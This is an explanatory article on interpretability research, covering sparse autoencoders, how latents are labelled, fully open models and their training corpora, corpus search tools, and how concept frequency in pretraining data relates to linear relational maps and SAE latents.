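# Testing interpretability features against fully open pretraining data

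## Features, sparse autoencoders and models with public training data

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Much of the work on language models involves looking for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that seem to represent a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, legal language or an apostrophe. Researchers have extracted millions of candidate features, but it is hard to tell which are real. For a handful of models, the developers have published the training text, which provides another source of evidence. Anyone can count how often a concept occurs in that text, estimate which documents mattered for a feature, or retrain the model without some of the documents.

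### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. Most research on features uses these lists from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports lengths of 512 for Pythia-70M (a small research model), 4,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 for Llama-3.1-70B.

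Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give two reasons to doubt that each number in an activation tracks one concept. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and there is little reason to expect a concept in the residual stream to line up with a single coordinate. The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of the coordinates. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

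Representing concepts as directions also allows a model to hold more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent additional concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) adopted this hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Directions that overlap slightly interfere with one another, so activity along one registers faintly along the others. This interference is low only if features are sparse, with few of them active on any one token.

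### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes in a model's activations and rebuilds each one from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. In the design of Cunningham and colleagues, the encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix M, adds a bias b, and turns negative results into zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

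c = ReLU(Mx + b)

The result c is the sparse code, with one number per latent and zeros in most places. Each row of M is the direction f of one latent. The decoder adds these directions up, each in the amount that the code gives:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training adjusts M and b, over millions of activations, to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The sparsity penalty ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the entries in the code, and a larger α pushes more of them to zero.

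In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The biases are zero and α is 0.1. For the activation (2, 0.1), the encoder's products are 2, −0.91 and −1.09, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (2, 0). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2, for a loss of 0.21. A code of about (2.06, 0.12, 0) would reconstruct the activation exactly, but its penalty alone would be 0.217, so the sparser code has a slightly lower loss.

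The same toy example also shows interference. If the concepts behind latents 1 and 2 are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), and the encoder outputs a strength of 1 for each, half the true value. So three features fit into two dimensions only if they rarely occur together.

Among later designs, Anthropic's SAEs learn separate weights for the encoder and the decoder. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of the code, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in a primer on the method in *Position*. The dictionaries have also grown. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents never activated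 over a sample of ten million tokens.

An SAE is therefore an imperfect copy, trained separately on text and at a size that its makers chose. Many papers immediately call its units features. The term "latent", used in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), leaves open whether a unit matches anything in the model, and a latent is best treated as a candidate feature until someone has tested it. One reason for caution is an evaluation on Google's Gemma 2 9B, reviewed by Peng and colleagues, that used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that read SAE latents did no better than classifiers that read the raw activations. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still valuable for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. They may well be right, but this use makes checking more urgent, because an unexpected concept has no prior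 definition to check it against. The standard quality scores for SAEs are also open to doubt.

### How latents get their labels

The latents in a trained dictionary have no names. The simplest way to name one is to read the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. Doing this by hand is impractical for thousands of latents, so researchers usually use a language model. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues adopted from researchers at OpenAI, a language model reads samples of activating text and writes a description of the latent. The model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will activate on other text. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

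Scores vary widely across the first five latents of one of their dictionaries, which are in arbitrary order. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than a label with no predictive value. The highest score, 0.57, went to a label that describes a response to the number 5 and a weaker response to personal names. A description can therefore score well by predicting a latent's activity even if the latent does not stand for a single concept.

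Labels also depend on what information the labelling model is given. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, has a page for latent 90074 of an SAE on Olmo 3 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). One labelling model labelled the latent "grading and assessment"; another produced "words related to evaluating or assessing student work and performance". The latent is active on 0.18% of tokens, and the words it promotes most in the model's output include "papers", "grading" and "essays". For a different latent of the same SAE, Neuronpedia displays the labelling model's working instead of a label. The model had grouped activating tokens such as "chamber" and "dust" with promoted words such as "compartment" and "slots", and chose "parts, compartments, and openings". Such a label combines evidence about two separate things, when a latent is active and what it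 does.

### Three claims about a feature

Latent 556, which Cunningham and colleagues found in a Pythia model, is a good example because its concept, the apostrophe, is simple. Someone who calls it a real feature could mean any of three things.

The description claim is that the feature's label correctly describes when the feature is active. For latent 556, the evidence is a tally of the tokens that activate it. Most are apostrophes, especially at high activation, and the tokens that activate it weakly are mainly other punctuation. But the latent does not respond to every apostrophe. A second latent responds to the one in "they'll", and a third to the one in "don't". The label "apostrophes" is therefore accurate about what activates latent 556, but it also includes apostrophes that the latent misses. Templeton and colleagues test for specificity, which they define as the concept being reliably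 present when the feature is active. A latent can pass that test even if it misses most instances of its concept.

The use claim is that the model's computation depends on the feature. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by subtracting the latent's contribution from the residual stream and comparing the model's predictions before and after. The score for "s" as the next token fell more than any other, as expected if the model relies on the latent to complete possessives and words like "let's". Templeton and colleagues' counterpart to the use claim is "influence on behavior", meaning that changing a feature's activation produces relevant behaviour. Removing a feature gives stricter evidence about what the model does on ordinary text, because turning a feature up far beyond its normal range shows only that later layers can respond to it.

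The origin claim is that particular training data caused the feature to form. For latent 556, the claim might be that possessives and contractions in the Pile, the public corpus used to train Pythia, produced it. This is plausible, but neither the tally nor the removal experiment tests it. Finding millions of apostrophes in the Pile would not establish it either, since any large English corpus has them. The feature might have formed from news reports alone, from dialogue in novels, or from almost any English text. To choose among these explanations, someone has to connect the feature to specific documents, and ideally change those documents and see whether the feature changes.

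Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others. A direction can track a concept perfectly even if no later layer uses it, in which case the description claim is true and the use claim is false. A model can also depend heavily on a feature whose label is wrong. Even when both the label and the use are firmly established, the training documents that produced the feature can remain unknown.

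Writers have used "faithful" and related words for all three, which causes confusion. Peng and colleagues are talking about descriptions when they say that SAE features "can be explained with much higher fidelity" than neurons. Templeton and colleagues are talking about whether the model uses the features when they concede that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features "faithfully capture model computations". Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) are talking about the training data when they write in *OLMoTrace* that their tool, which finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text, "faithfully retrieves all matches". The word fits each case because it means only "true to something", without specifying what. A careless reader of *OLMoTrace* could mistake a complete list of matches for a list of causes, which Liu and colleagues explicitly warn against.

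### What "fully open" means

Developers of open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, publish the final weights but not the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code, and usually with checkpoints and the order of the data, and each of these makes a different test possible. *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) draws the same contrast between Ai2's models and most open-weight ones.

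Researchers who have the training corpus can count how often a concept appears and use specialised search tools to find the passages that mention it. They can also check whether the model was trained on a particular document. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate which kinds of writing a model's social reasoning comes from, and notes that such estimates are valid only if the researchers can confirm that the model was trained on those documents.

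The exact batch order records which documents went into each step of training, which the corpus alone does not show. Researchers can use it to work out what the model had been trained on by any given step. By examining a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, they can see roughly when a feature appears and compare that point with the batch order. They can also resume training from a checkpoint on different data.

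With the training code, researchers can test an origin claim most directly, by retraining the model without the suspected documents. If training is not exactly repeatable, some of the difference between the two runs will be numerical noise. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) describes a training codebase in which the same configuration always produces the same results, even if the run stops and resumes.

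### The fully open models of late 2026

The oldest suite still in regular use is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, more than 800 gigabytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, using the same data order for every size. Pythia is weak by current standards. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. This weakness limits which features researchers can test, because Pythia has no feature for a concept it never learned.

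Ai2's own line began with OLMo-7B, which was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens from the Dolma corpus, according to *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026). Later versions have more complicated training data. For OLMo 2 32B, Liu and colleagues count about 3.1 billion documents for pretraining, 81 million for a middle stage and 1.7 million for the final instruction training. A feature in the finished model could result partly from any of these stages.

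Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs among the released items. Olmo 3's corpus, Dolma 3, holds about 1.26 billion documents by Ai2's count. Ai2's news page lists no Olmo 4 release from August to November 2026, though Ai2 released new code for training large models in October.

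Ai2 released Olmicro, a related set of five small models, on November 30, 2026. The models have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and come with 1,707 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 training steps apart. Ai2 reports that pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs, so an outside group could plausibly retrain it several times, leaving out different documents each time. However, 80% of Olmicro's layers are recurrent and only 20% use full attention, so findings about its features may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

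Apertus is a Swiss model family from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model* reports that the original models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The team also published intermediate checkpoints, according to *Apertus*, a post on an open-source forum. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announces an update that handles images and audio, and 16 compact models that demonstrate distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Tracing a distilled model's features back to training data is harder, because part of what the model learned came through the larger model.

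The largest fully open effort is Marin, a project of the nonprofit-funded lab Open Athena. In October 2026 it released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of which are active on any token. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, says that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public. On November 5, Marin finished pretraining a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

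The number of mentions in Marin's public files can differ a good deal from the number the model read, because some documents recur many times in training. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the pipeline, which starts from 152 open datasets, removes 2.33 billion duplicate documents, and then uses about 1,000 small training runs to decide how often to sample each category of text.

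### Which of these models have SAEs

Most published SAEs belong to models whose training data is secret. Of the 40 models that Neuronpedia listed in October 2026, 18 were versions of Gemma, 12 of Alibaba's Qwen and 3 of Llama. Only three, Pythia-70M and the two sizes of Olmo 3, were fully open. Google DeepMind released large SAE collections for Gemma under the name Gemma Scope, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When a model's training data is secret, researchers can test description and use claims as well as for any other model, but they cannot directly test origin claims.

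Among fully open models, Olmo 3 now has the best coverage. decoderesearch's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library* offers SAEs for layers 4, 16 and 28 of the 7B base model, and Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1125-32B* hosts a May 2026 SAE by Bartosz Cywinski for the 32B model. dams2005's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* provides seven unlabelled SAEs, with up to 163,840 latents each, for the 7B version that reasons step by step before answering. Apertus has a set of SAEs by a single contributor, snae, in *sae_apertus8binstruct*. Marin is not on Neuronpedia's list.

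Several of these releases use different text for the SAE than the model was trained on. The Neuronpedia page for the grading latent draws its examples from the Pile, although Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3. dams2005 collected activations on a sample of an older Dolma, version 1.6, plus some instruction data. The Apertus repository also carries a tag for the Pile. The features can still be compared with the real corpus, but someone has to run the model on that corpus first. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and Cunningham and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Pythia-410M on about 7 million activations from the Pile's first 10,000 documents.

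## Counting how often a concept appears in a training corpus

Comparing a feature with a training corpus usually starts with counting how often the corresponding concept appears in the corpus. This count is useful partly because common concepts seem more likely than rare ones to have a feature that researchers can find. Because a computer cannot search text for a concept directly, researchers have to choose which strings (exact sequences of characters, such as "Golden Gate Bridge") stand for the concept and decide what counts as one appearance.

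### Units of counting

The simplest method is to count string matches, so a travel guide that names Paris 300 times adds 300 to the total. Document frequency instead counts the documents that contain the string, so the same guide adds one. The choice matters when documents are very long. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia et al., 2023) found that the longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of more than 28 million tokens.

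Corpora differ in size, so comparing how often a concept appears in them requires a rate, such as mentions per billion tokens. Elazar and colleagues estimate that OpenWebText, a small web corpus, contains 364,000 email addresses and that the Pile contains 19.9 million, about 55 times as many. Per billion tokens, OpenWebText has about 47,000 and the Pile about 70,000, or 1.5 times as many.

When converting counts to rates, it is easy to divide by the wrong token total. In the same paper's table of rates, the figures for three other web corpora (C4, mC4-en and OSCAR) make sense only if their token totals were swapped. Dividing C4's count of email addresses by its own token total gives about 50,000 per billion tokens, but the table lists 3,000. Token totals also depend on how software splits the text. Elazar and colleagues count 286 billion tokens in the Pile, whereas Liu, Min and colleagues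 (2024), in *Infini-gram*, count 380 billion.

For a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", researchers usually count co-occurrences of the subject and the object, here "France" and "Paris". They can look for both terms in the same document or in the same training sequence, which is the fixed-length stretch of text that a model processes at once. Training software cuts long documents into several sequences, so a book that mentions France only in its first chapter and Paris only in its last contains a document-level co-occurrence even though the model never processed the two words together.

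### How the search tools work

WIMBD, a toolkit built by Elazar and colleagues, has two functions, count and search. Count reads the entire corpus once, splitting it among many processors and adding up their tallies. When there are too many different items to hold in memory, such as every ten-word phrase, it stores shortened codes for them, which causes occasional errors when two items get the same code. Search uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. This gives document frequencies quickly, and intersecting two lists gives a document co-occurrence count.

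Infini-gram counts strings of any length using a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in the text to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Liu, Min and colleagues illustrate it with the string "aabaca". Numbering its positions from 0, the sorted suffixes are:

| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| aabaca | 0 |
| abaca | 1 |
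| aca | 3 |
| baca | 2 |
| ca | 4 |

Each occurrence of "a" starts a suffix, and these suffixes fill the first four rows, so the count is four. The software finds the first and last matching rows by repeatedly halving the list, so doubling the corpus adds only about one step to each search. Liu and colleagues report an average of under 20 milliseconds per count on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token. It can also return documents that match searches combining terms with AND and OR.

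*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the storage by compressing the text and keeping only a sample of the suffix positions, from which the software recovers the others when needed. The index is 44% of the size of the corpus, and the team has indexed 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile. Counting a short query takes up to 0.4 seconds. Infini-gram mini searches characters instead of tokens, so a query for "lead" also matches "leader" and "misleading" unless the researcher adds spaces or punctuation.

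OLMoTrace, which is built on infini-gram, matches a model's output with its training text. It finds the longest matching passages in a response, keeps those with the rarest combinations of tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Liu and colleagues' *OLMoTrace* paper reports that this took about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length. The tool cannot search for a feature because it does not examine the model's activations, and the cap of ten documents per passage makes it unsuitable for counting.

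None of these tools can easily show what data a model had been trained on by a given point in training. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) built Batch Search for this purpose in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. It goes through the tokenised batches in the order the model received them and records the position of every search term. Searching some 2 trillion tokens of Dolma for about 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 CPUs. The results give a running total for each checkpoint, with co-occurrences counted within training sequences. The method requires the exact batches. Merullo and colleagues did not have them for GPT-J, an older model trained on the Pile, so they used WIMBD's whole-corpus counts instead.

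### How much the choice of count matters

For the final OLMo checkpoint, Merullo and colleagues also plotted co-occurrence counts from Batch Search against WIMBD's whole-document counts. The fitted line had a slope of 0.94, and the correlation was 0.99. They attribute the gap to whole-document counting, which overcounts pairs that are far apart. A researcher who needs only approximate totals for a finished model can therefore use the document counts, which take less computation. However, both methods searched the same corpus for the same strings, so both counts will be wrong if a string is a poor stand-in for a concept.

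Using another source in place of the corpus is much riskier. Some studies have judged how rare an entity is from its frequency in Wikidata, a public database of facts. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on the entities in Wikidata5M, a subset of the database, by comparing each entity's number of matches in Dolma with the number of Wikidata facts in which it is the subject or object. On a logarithmic scale, the Pearson correlation was only 0.291, so one count accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. The rank correlation was 0.255. Some of this mismatch may come from Dolma, since a name that is also an ordinary word collects many false matches, but the correlation is still too low for Wikidata to replace the corpus when the corpus is available.

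Duplicates can also change a count substantially. Elazar and colleagues found that 66% of documents in the Pile and 49% of those in RedPajama, another public corpus, have the same text as at least one other document. Keeping one copy of each would shrink the Pile from 211 million documents to about 137 million. The full count is better for estimating a model's exposure to a concept, because the model was trained on the repetitions, including those from sources that the Pile's makers deliberately repeated. The deduplicated count is better for estimating how many different contexts the concept appears in.

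### Where strings and concepts come apart

Many words have several senses. A search for "lead" finds the metal, but also dog leads, sales leads and people who lead teams. Searching for "lead pipe" and "lead poisoning" removes most of the false matches but misses many genuine mentions.

Most things also have several names. He and colleagues considered software that recognises names in context, but the fast version was imprecise and the accurate version, a large language model, was too slow for 11 terabytes of text. They instead searched for every alias that Wikidata5M lists for an entity and added up the matches. This can count one mention twice. If the list includes both "Maradona" and "Diego Maradona", every use of the full name matches both.

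A concept can have different names in different languages, but some names are spelled the same in several, which makes it hard to count each language separately. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used WIMBD to count 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The Chinese names for France and Paris are unlikely to appear in text in other languages, so they give a fairly clean count for Chinese. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so both languages get the same combined total, and adding the two would count every document twice. A count in a single language can also understate what a model had the chance to learn. In Catalan, the model correctly recalled 384 facts whose counts were below the threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer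 from English, where the same facts were common.

Paraphrase is harder to handle, because nobody can list every way to express an idea. Merullo and colleagues give the example of "researching history" and "historian", where counting documents that contain both phrases misses many passages from which a model could learn what a historian does. For an abstract concept such as deception, the documents that use the word may hardly overlap with the documents that are deceptive. A search for "deception" would miss almost all fraudulent emails, and it could return psychology papers that discuss deception but aren't deceptive.

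### Correcting a raw count

Two measurements help to correct these errors. Precision is the share of matches that are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine mentions that the search finds. Multiplying the raw count by precision removes the false matches, and dividing by recall adds back the missed mentions:

estimated mentions = raw count × precision ÷ recall

In an invented example, a search for "lead" in a corpus of 100 billion tokens returns 2,000,000 matches. A researcher reads 200 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 30 refer to the metal, so precision is 0.15 and about 300,000 matches are genuine. The researcher then reads randomly chosen passages until finding 50 mentions of the metal in any wording. The search finds 40 of these and misses 10, such as "Pb" and the French word "plomb", so recall is 0.8. The corrected estimate is 300,000 ÷ 0.8 = 375,000 mentions, or 3,750 per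 billion tokens, compared with 20,000 per billion before correction.

The samples are small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 240,000 to 510,000. Measuring recall also requires a lot of reading, because at 3,750 mentions per billion tokens, it takes about 13 million tokens to find 50 mentions. Searching only chemistry texts would be quicker but would probably overstate recall, because chemists tend to call the metal by its name.

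Elazar and colleagues corrected their counts of personal information for precision but not for recall, which they describe as challenging to estimate. Their search for phone numbers in The Stack, a corpus of computer code, returned 505 million matches. Only 9% of the matches they checked by hand were phone numbers, so they reduced the estimate to 45 million. Precision also varied widely between corpora. In their search for email addresses, all the matches they checked from RedPajama were correct, compared with 43% of those from the Pile. A researcher therefore cannot assume that precision measured for one search in one corpus holds elsewhere, or that errors cancel out when comparing two concepts.

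### Counting by meaning

Researchers can also count a concept by running a classifier on each passage instead of searching for a list of strings. Elazar and colleagues counted toxic language both ways, using a word list and a classifier trained on 200,000 examples based on Wikipedia and Twitter. In C4, the word list flagged 0.01% of documents and the classifier flagged 5.75%, probably because C4's makers had already removed documents containing words on a similar list, leaving toxic passages that avoid those words. In peS2o, a corpus of academic papers, the word list flagged more documents than the classifier, 17% against 9.6%. The classifier marks a document as toxic if it flags even one sentence, which makes long documents more likely to count. Neither method gives the true figure, so a classifier needs the same checks of precision and recall as a string search.

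A search can also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, to accept near-synonyms as well as exact matches. *SoftMatcha* (2025) describes such a tool for corpora of billions of words, and *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) extends the approach to trillions. These tools should find many paraphrases, but they are less likely to help find deception, because a lie can use the same words as an honest statement.

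For concepts like that, a practical approach is to write a definition, draw a random sample of documents, and have people or a language model judge whether each one meets it. Multiplying the share that does by the number of documents in the corpus gives an estimate without a full scan. This works poorly for rare concepts, since even a large sample may contain only a few cases.

A count used to test a latent should be made without that latent. Running the model over the corpus and recording every document that activates the latent requires no definition of the concept and handles paraphrase and other languages automatically, but it makes the test circular. Suppose a latent is labeled "deception" but actually responds to apologies. Using it to count deception would produce a count of apologies, and this count would match the latent's activity perfectly. The same would happen with any label,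 so the match is no evidence that the label is right. How often a latent activates is useful only for comparison with a count made by other means.

The circularity can be less obvious when a classifier takes its definition from a labelling model's description of the latent, because the classifier may inherit the latent's quirks. If researchers know the concept in advance, they can avoid this by writing the definition before they look at the latent. When the SAE has turned up an unexpected concept, the definition has to come from the latent, but researchers can finalize its wording and then have a judge who cannot see the activations apply it to new text.

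## How concept frequency relates to whether a feature is found

Researchers have compared corpus counts with two kinds of candidate feature: linear maps for relations, such as country to capital, and SAE latents for single concepts, such as a city or a chemical element. They find both kinds more reliably when the training text mentions the concept often. For latents, however, this may be largely due to how SAEs learn, and a language model can encode information about a concept that has no latent.

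### How a linear relational embedding works

To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from the name to "trumpet" through a nonlinear computation that spans many layers. A linear relational embedding (LRE) approximates this computation with a single linear map for all musicians. Merullo and colleagues used LREs to study the effect of frequency, with a method and a dataset of facts that Hernandez and colleagues published in 2024.

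The input to the map is s, the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer. The output is o, the activation at the end of the prompt in the final layer, from which the model predicts the next token. F is the model's own computation of o from s. Near one subject's activation, sᵢ, small changes in s produce roughly proportional changes in o. The Jacobian, Jᵢ, is a table of the rates at which each number in o changes with each number in s.

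Merullo and colleagues computed the Jacobian for eight examples of each relation, using prompts that also contained other facts of the same kind. Averaging over the examples gives the map:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

o ≈ βWs + b

W is a matrix, and b is constant across subjects. The multiplier β compensates for the averaged matrix's weak response to differences between subjects. Merullo and colleagues chose β separately for each relation.

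The same steps work for single numbers. Suppose F(s) = s² and the examples are s = 1 and s = 2. The slopes there are 2 and 4, which average to W = 3. The constants are 1 − 2 = −1 and 4 − 8 = −4, which average to b = −2.5. With β = 1, the map gives 2 for s = 1.5, close to the true value of 2.25. For s = 3 it gives 6.5, well below the true 9. An LRE therefore works across a whole relation only if the model's computation is nearly linear over all the subjects.

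Two scores measure how well the map works. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the model produce the same next token, whether or not that token is correct. Causality is the share of edits that change the model's answer to the intended one. For example, researchers run the map backwards to work out how to alter the activation for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar", then make the change and check what the model predicts. Causality is the better evidence for a use claim because it depends on how the model's later layers respond to the edit.

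Merullo and colleagues also rely mostly on causality because faithfulness can be high simply when a model keeps predicting the same token, as early checkpoints often do. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) gives the same warning. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues report an extreme case in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), a study of Olmo 3 7B. Two relations, the birth years and election years of presidents, at first had perfect faithfulness scores of 1.000 because the map and the model were both producing a blank space before the year. After a correction, the scores were 0.74 and 0.79.

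### Co-occurrence counts and linear maps

Merullo and colleagues started with 25 factual relations covering 10,488 distinct subjects and objects. They dropped one, which matched landmarks to continents, because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. They fitted LREs in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they used eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. For each relation, they compared causality with the average number of times its subjects and objects co-occurred in the training text up to that point.

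Causality correlated more strongly with subject-object co-occurrence (Pearson r = 0.82) than with counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). This order is expected if models learn a relation from passages that mention both terms, since a corpus can mention each term often but rarely mention them together.

Merullo and colleagues count a relation as nearly perfectly linear when its causality is above 0.9. Average causality exceeds this level once a relation's pairs co-occur in the pretraining data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. OLMo-1B, the smallest model, required the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish that size is the reason. Some relations below these thresholds also have good linear maps, so the thresholds are the frequencies above which a good map is very likely, not the minimum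 for having one.

The thresholds are averages over a relation, so they do not mean that each fact needs 1,000 mentions. For example, a relation with 100 pairs would average 1,000 co-occurrences per pair if ten pairs co-occurred 10,000 times each and the other ninety never did.

The thresholds also seem to depend on the total number of co-occurrences rather than their rate. A total of 1,000 co-occurrences amounts to one per 41 million tokens at the first checkpoint and one per 2 billion at the last, but relations that have passed the threshold tend to have high causality at both. Training time alone cannot explain this, because the most common relations already have good maps at the first checkpoint.

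Rare relations can be an exception to the usual link between knowing facts and representing them linearly. When asked which constellation a star belongs to, OLMo-7B was right 84% of the time, but causality was 44%. The stars and constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average in the whole corpus. The model evidently has a way to answer, but no single linear map captures it. Causality also sometimes exceeded accuracy during training. For the relation between foods and their countries, causality reached 65% while accuracy was still 42%. Such gaps narrowed with more training, and in the final model the two scores differed by 11 percentage points on average.

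The link with frequency is weaker outside factual relations. For eight commonsense relations, such as the one between a task and the kind of person who does it, the correlation in OLMo-7B was 0.42. Co-occurrence may be a worse measure of exposure for these relations, because texts can express them in many more ways.

Liu and colleagues' study of factual recall in 12 languages used the same 7B model and corpus. At a late checkpoint, the probability of recalling a fact correctly had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of the fact's document co-occurrence count. Predicting recall of individual facts was much harder. For English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of facts correctly. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it recalls every fact would be almost as accurate. The LRE thresholds may also predict individual cases poorly, even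 if the overall trend is strong.

### A less clear result in Olmo 3

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison on Olmo 3 7B, using 28 relations from the same dataset. They again found a link between co-occurrence and linearity, but it was weaker. Counts of the object alone predicted linearity better than co-occurrence did.

| | Merullo and colleagues | Rohweder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
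| Models | OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B | Olmo 3 7B |
| Score | Causality | Faithfulness |
| Type of correlation | Pearson | Spearman (by rank) |
| Subject–object co-occurrence | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject count | 0.66 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Object count | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The two studies used different scores and counted pairs differently. Rohweder and colleagues counted pairs that appeared anywhere in the same document, while Merullo and colleagues counted only those in the same training sequence. Faithfulness scores may also be higher for relations with a few common answers. For the relation between people and their universities, the model predicted the token "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that prediction without distinguishing one university from another. The newer study therefore shows that the strength of the link depends on how researchers measure linearity, but it does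 not refute the older study.

Part of the newer study tests only the relation between a country and its capital, which removes many of the differences between relations such as capitals and mothers. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and whose capital the model named correctly. The LRE produced the right capital for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the thirteen added countries, which are rarer in text. Its mistakes included answering "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with linear maps working less well for rare entities.

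Rohweder and colleagues also propose that a linear map works well when the subject's activation already evokes the answer before the model processes the question. They built a score from prompts of the form "{} is known for", which contain no information about the relation, and checked how highly it ranked the answer that the model would later give. This score had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Under this explanation, frequency might affect linearity only indirectly. For example, training on texts about France that mention Paris could make "France" evoke "Paris".

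They also found that the model associated the star name "rho01 Cnc" with terms such as "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control, a way of automating machine tools. Obscure catalogue names for stars are easy to confuse with other terms as well as rare, so rarity alone may not explain the low causality that Merullo and colleagues measured.

### Frequency and latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

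The evidence for SAE latents comes mainly from Templeton and colleagues, who checked which concepts had a dedicated latent in their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and chose words with few other common meanings.

For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt and took the five latents most active on the last token. A language model described each latent, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. A latent described as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a latent for Feynman, but one described with "especially Richard Feynman" would just qualify.

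They then counted each name in text similar to the SAE's training data by searching for it with a space on either side. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all had none. In all four categories, larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts.

A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, meaning those that activated at least once over a sample of ten million tokens. The published shares of dead latents imply that the three SAEs had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million alive ones. A concept therefore needed about one mention per million tokens to have a 50% chance in the smallest SAE, and about one per 12 million in the largest. When Templeton and colleagues divided out the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

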